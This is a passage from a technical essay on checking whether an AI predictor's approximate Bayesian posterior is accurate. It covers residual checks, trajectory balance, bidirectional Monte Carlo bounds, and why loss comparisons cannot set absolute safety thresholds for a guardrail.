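$$r(h) = \ln w(h) - \ln q(h) - c$$

one hypothesis at a time. It is zero everywhere only if $q$ is the posterior and $c$ is $\ln Z$.

Generative flow networks use this idea for objects that they build in steps, such as a causal diagram to which the network adds one arrow at a time. Different sequences of steps can lead to the same diagram, so the network also learns or fixes probabilities for undoing the steps. One common training loss, called trajectory balance, is

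$$\left(\ln \frac{\hat Z \times \text{probability of building } h \text{ along this path}}{w(h) \times \text{probability of undoing } h \text{ along this path}}\right)^2,$$

where $\hat Z$ is a learned estimate of $Z$. If this loss is zero on every path, the network generates each diagram with exactly its posterior probability. Bengio and colleagues point to Deleu and colleagues' *Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (2022) as an early implementation.

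A small residual for every hypothesis is a strong guarantee, and it doesn't require estimating an entropy. If $|r(h)| \le \varepsilon$ for every hypothesis $h$, each $q(h)$ is within a factor of $e^{2\varepsilon}$ of the true posterior probability. With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, every probability is correct to within about 2%.

In practice, developers can check the residual only on a sample. Suppose three hypotheses have weights of 0.002, 0.001 and 0.027, so their posterior probabilities are 6.7%, 3.3% and 90%, but an approximation gives them 66%, 33% and 1%. For each of the first two, $\ln w - \ln q$ is −5.80. If a developer checks 20 hypotheses drawn from the approximation, there is an 82% chance that the sample never includes the third. The residual then appears to be zero, although the approximation gives only 1% to a hypothesis whose posterior probability is 90%.

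The same difficulty prevents a sample from giving a useful lower bound on entropy. A string from a pseudorandom generator is an extreme case. The hypothesis with the correct seed would have nearly all the posterior probability, but no feasible search would find it, so no check would include it.

A sampled check can certify claims only about the distribution from which the developer drew the queries. If 3,000 independent queries, kept out of training, all have residuals below $\varepsilon$, we can be 95% confident that at most about 0.1% of that distribution has larger residuals. That 0.1% may include the queries that matter most for safety, and deployment may bring queries from a different distribution.

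The conditions must also tie the predictor to its prior and data. It isn't enough to check that the probability of "A and B" equals the probability of A times the probability of B given A, because any coherent set of probabilities passes this test, including a prior that has never been updated on the data. Small inconsistencies can also accumulate. If each of 100 steps in a chain of reasoning is off by 0.01 nats in the same direction, the final probability is wrong by a factor of 2.7.

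### Bounds from both sides on simulated data

Unlike real data, simulated data come with an exact sample from the posterior. If a developer draws a hypothesis from the prior and then draws data from that hypothesis, the hypothesis is a random draw from the posterior given those data. Grosse, Ghahramani and Adams used this fact in *Sandwiching the Marginal Likelihood Using Bidirectional Monte Carlo* (2015) to bound $\ln Z$ from both sides.

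A simple version shows why it works. Averaging $\ln(w/q)$ over hypotheses drawn from the approximation $q$ gives a lower bound, and averaging it over draws from the posterior $P$ gives an upper bound:

$$\ln Z - \mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, P) \quad\text{and}\quad \ln Z + \mathrm{KL}(P \,\|\, q).$$

The gap between the two averages is the sum of the divergences in both directions. Measuring it requires neither $Z$ nor the posterior probabilities, and it is zero only if the approximation is exact.

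In the example with three hypotheses, the averages are −5.73 and 0.31, on either side of the true $\ln Z$ of −3.51. The gap of 6.0 nats reveals the error that the sampled residual would probably have missed. The gap reveals it because the hypothesis that $q$ neglects generated the data 90% of the time.

The full method narrows the bounds by passing through a series of distributions between the prior and the posterior. It gets the lower bound by running forward from a draw from the prior, and the upper bound by running backward from the hypothesis that generated the data. More intermediate steps usually make the gap smaller. The bounds hold on average, and although they can be wrong in a single run, they are unlikely to be far wrong.

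These bounds apply to data that the developer's prior and model could have generated. An inference method that works well on simulated data may do much worse on real data that look different. The bounds are also hard to apply to the Scientist AI. Its developers would train the predictor on one fixed dataset, so testing it on simulated datasets would mean training a new predictor on each. That would test the training procedure but not the predictor they intend to deploy. If the prior favours short programs, as Bengio and colleagues suggest it might, the simulated worlds would probably also be much simpler than the real one.

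### When comparisons are enough

Many decisions don't require an estimate of the irreducible loss. A developer choosing between two models needs only the difference between their losses, and the irreducible loss cancels out of that difference. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues defend much of their own work on these grounds, emphasising that uncertainty in the irreducible loss does not affect two of their main results, which describe how disagreement between models falls with size and with shared training.

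Their comparison of ensembles with larger models is a practical example. Pooling several models beats training one larger model whenever the loss saved by pooling exceeds the larger model's advantage over the average member, and a developer can measure both quantities directly. The pair of 371-million-parameter models described earlier beat a larger model trained on the same amount of data by 0.0056 nats per byte. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also compared the pair with a 598-million-parameter model that used more data and almost the same total training compute. The pair's advantage over that model was 0.00002 nats per byte, with a 95% interval from −0.0012 to 0.0014. A developer with that much compute can conclude that the two options are about equally good without knowing the entropy of web text.

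Forecasts that depend on the size of the excess loss are less certain. For pairs of Qwen models with a trillion parameters, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues project that disagreement would reveal 33% of the excess loss if the central estimate of the floor is right, and from 17% to 42% across the range of estimates.

Comparisons between predictors are usually enough for choosing a model or an architecture, and often for deciding whether a larger training run is worth its cost, since short-range forecasts of loss hardly depend on the floor. Comparisons can also disprove a claim of near-optimality. They are not enough for a safety threshold, which is absolute. Suppose the posterior probability of harm is 1% and a guardrail releases an answer only if the estimated probability is below 0.5%. A predictor that estimates 0.2% is better than one that estimates 0.1%, but the guardrail would wrongly release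 the answer with either.
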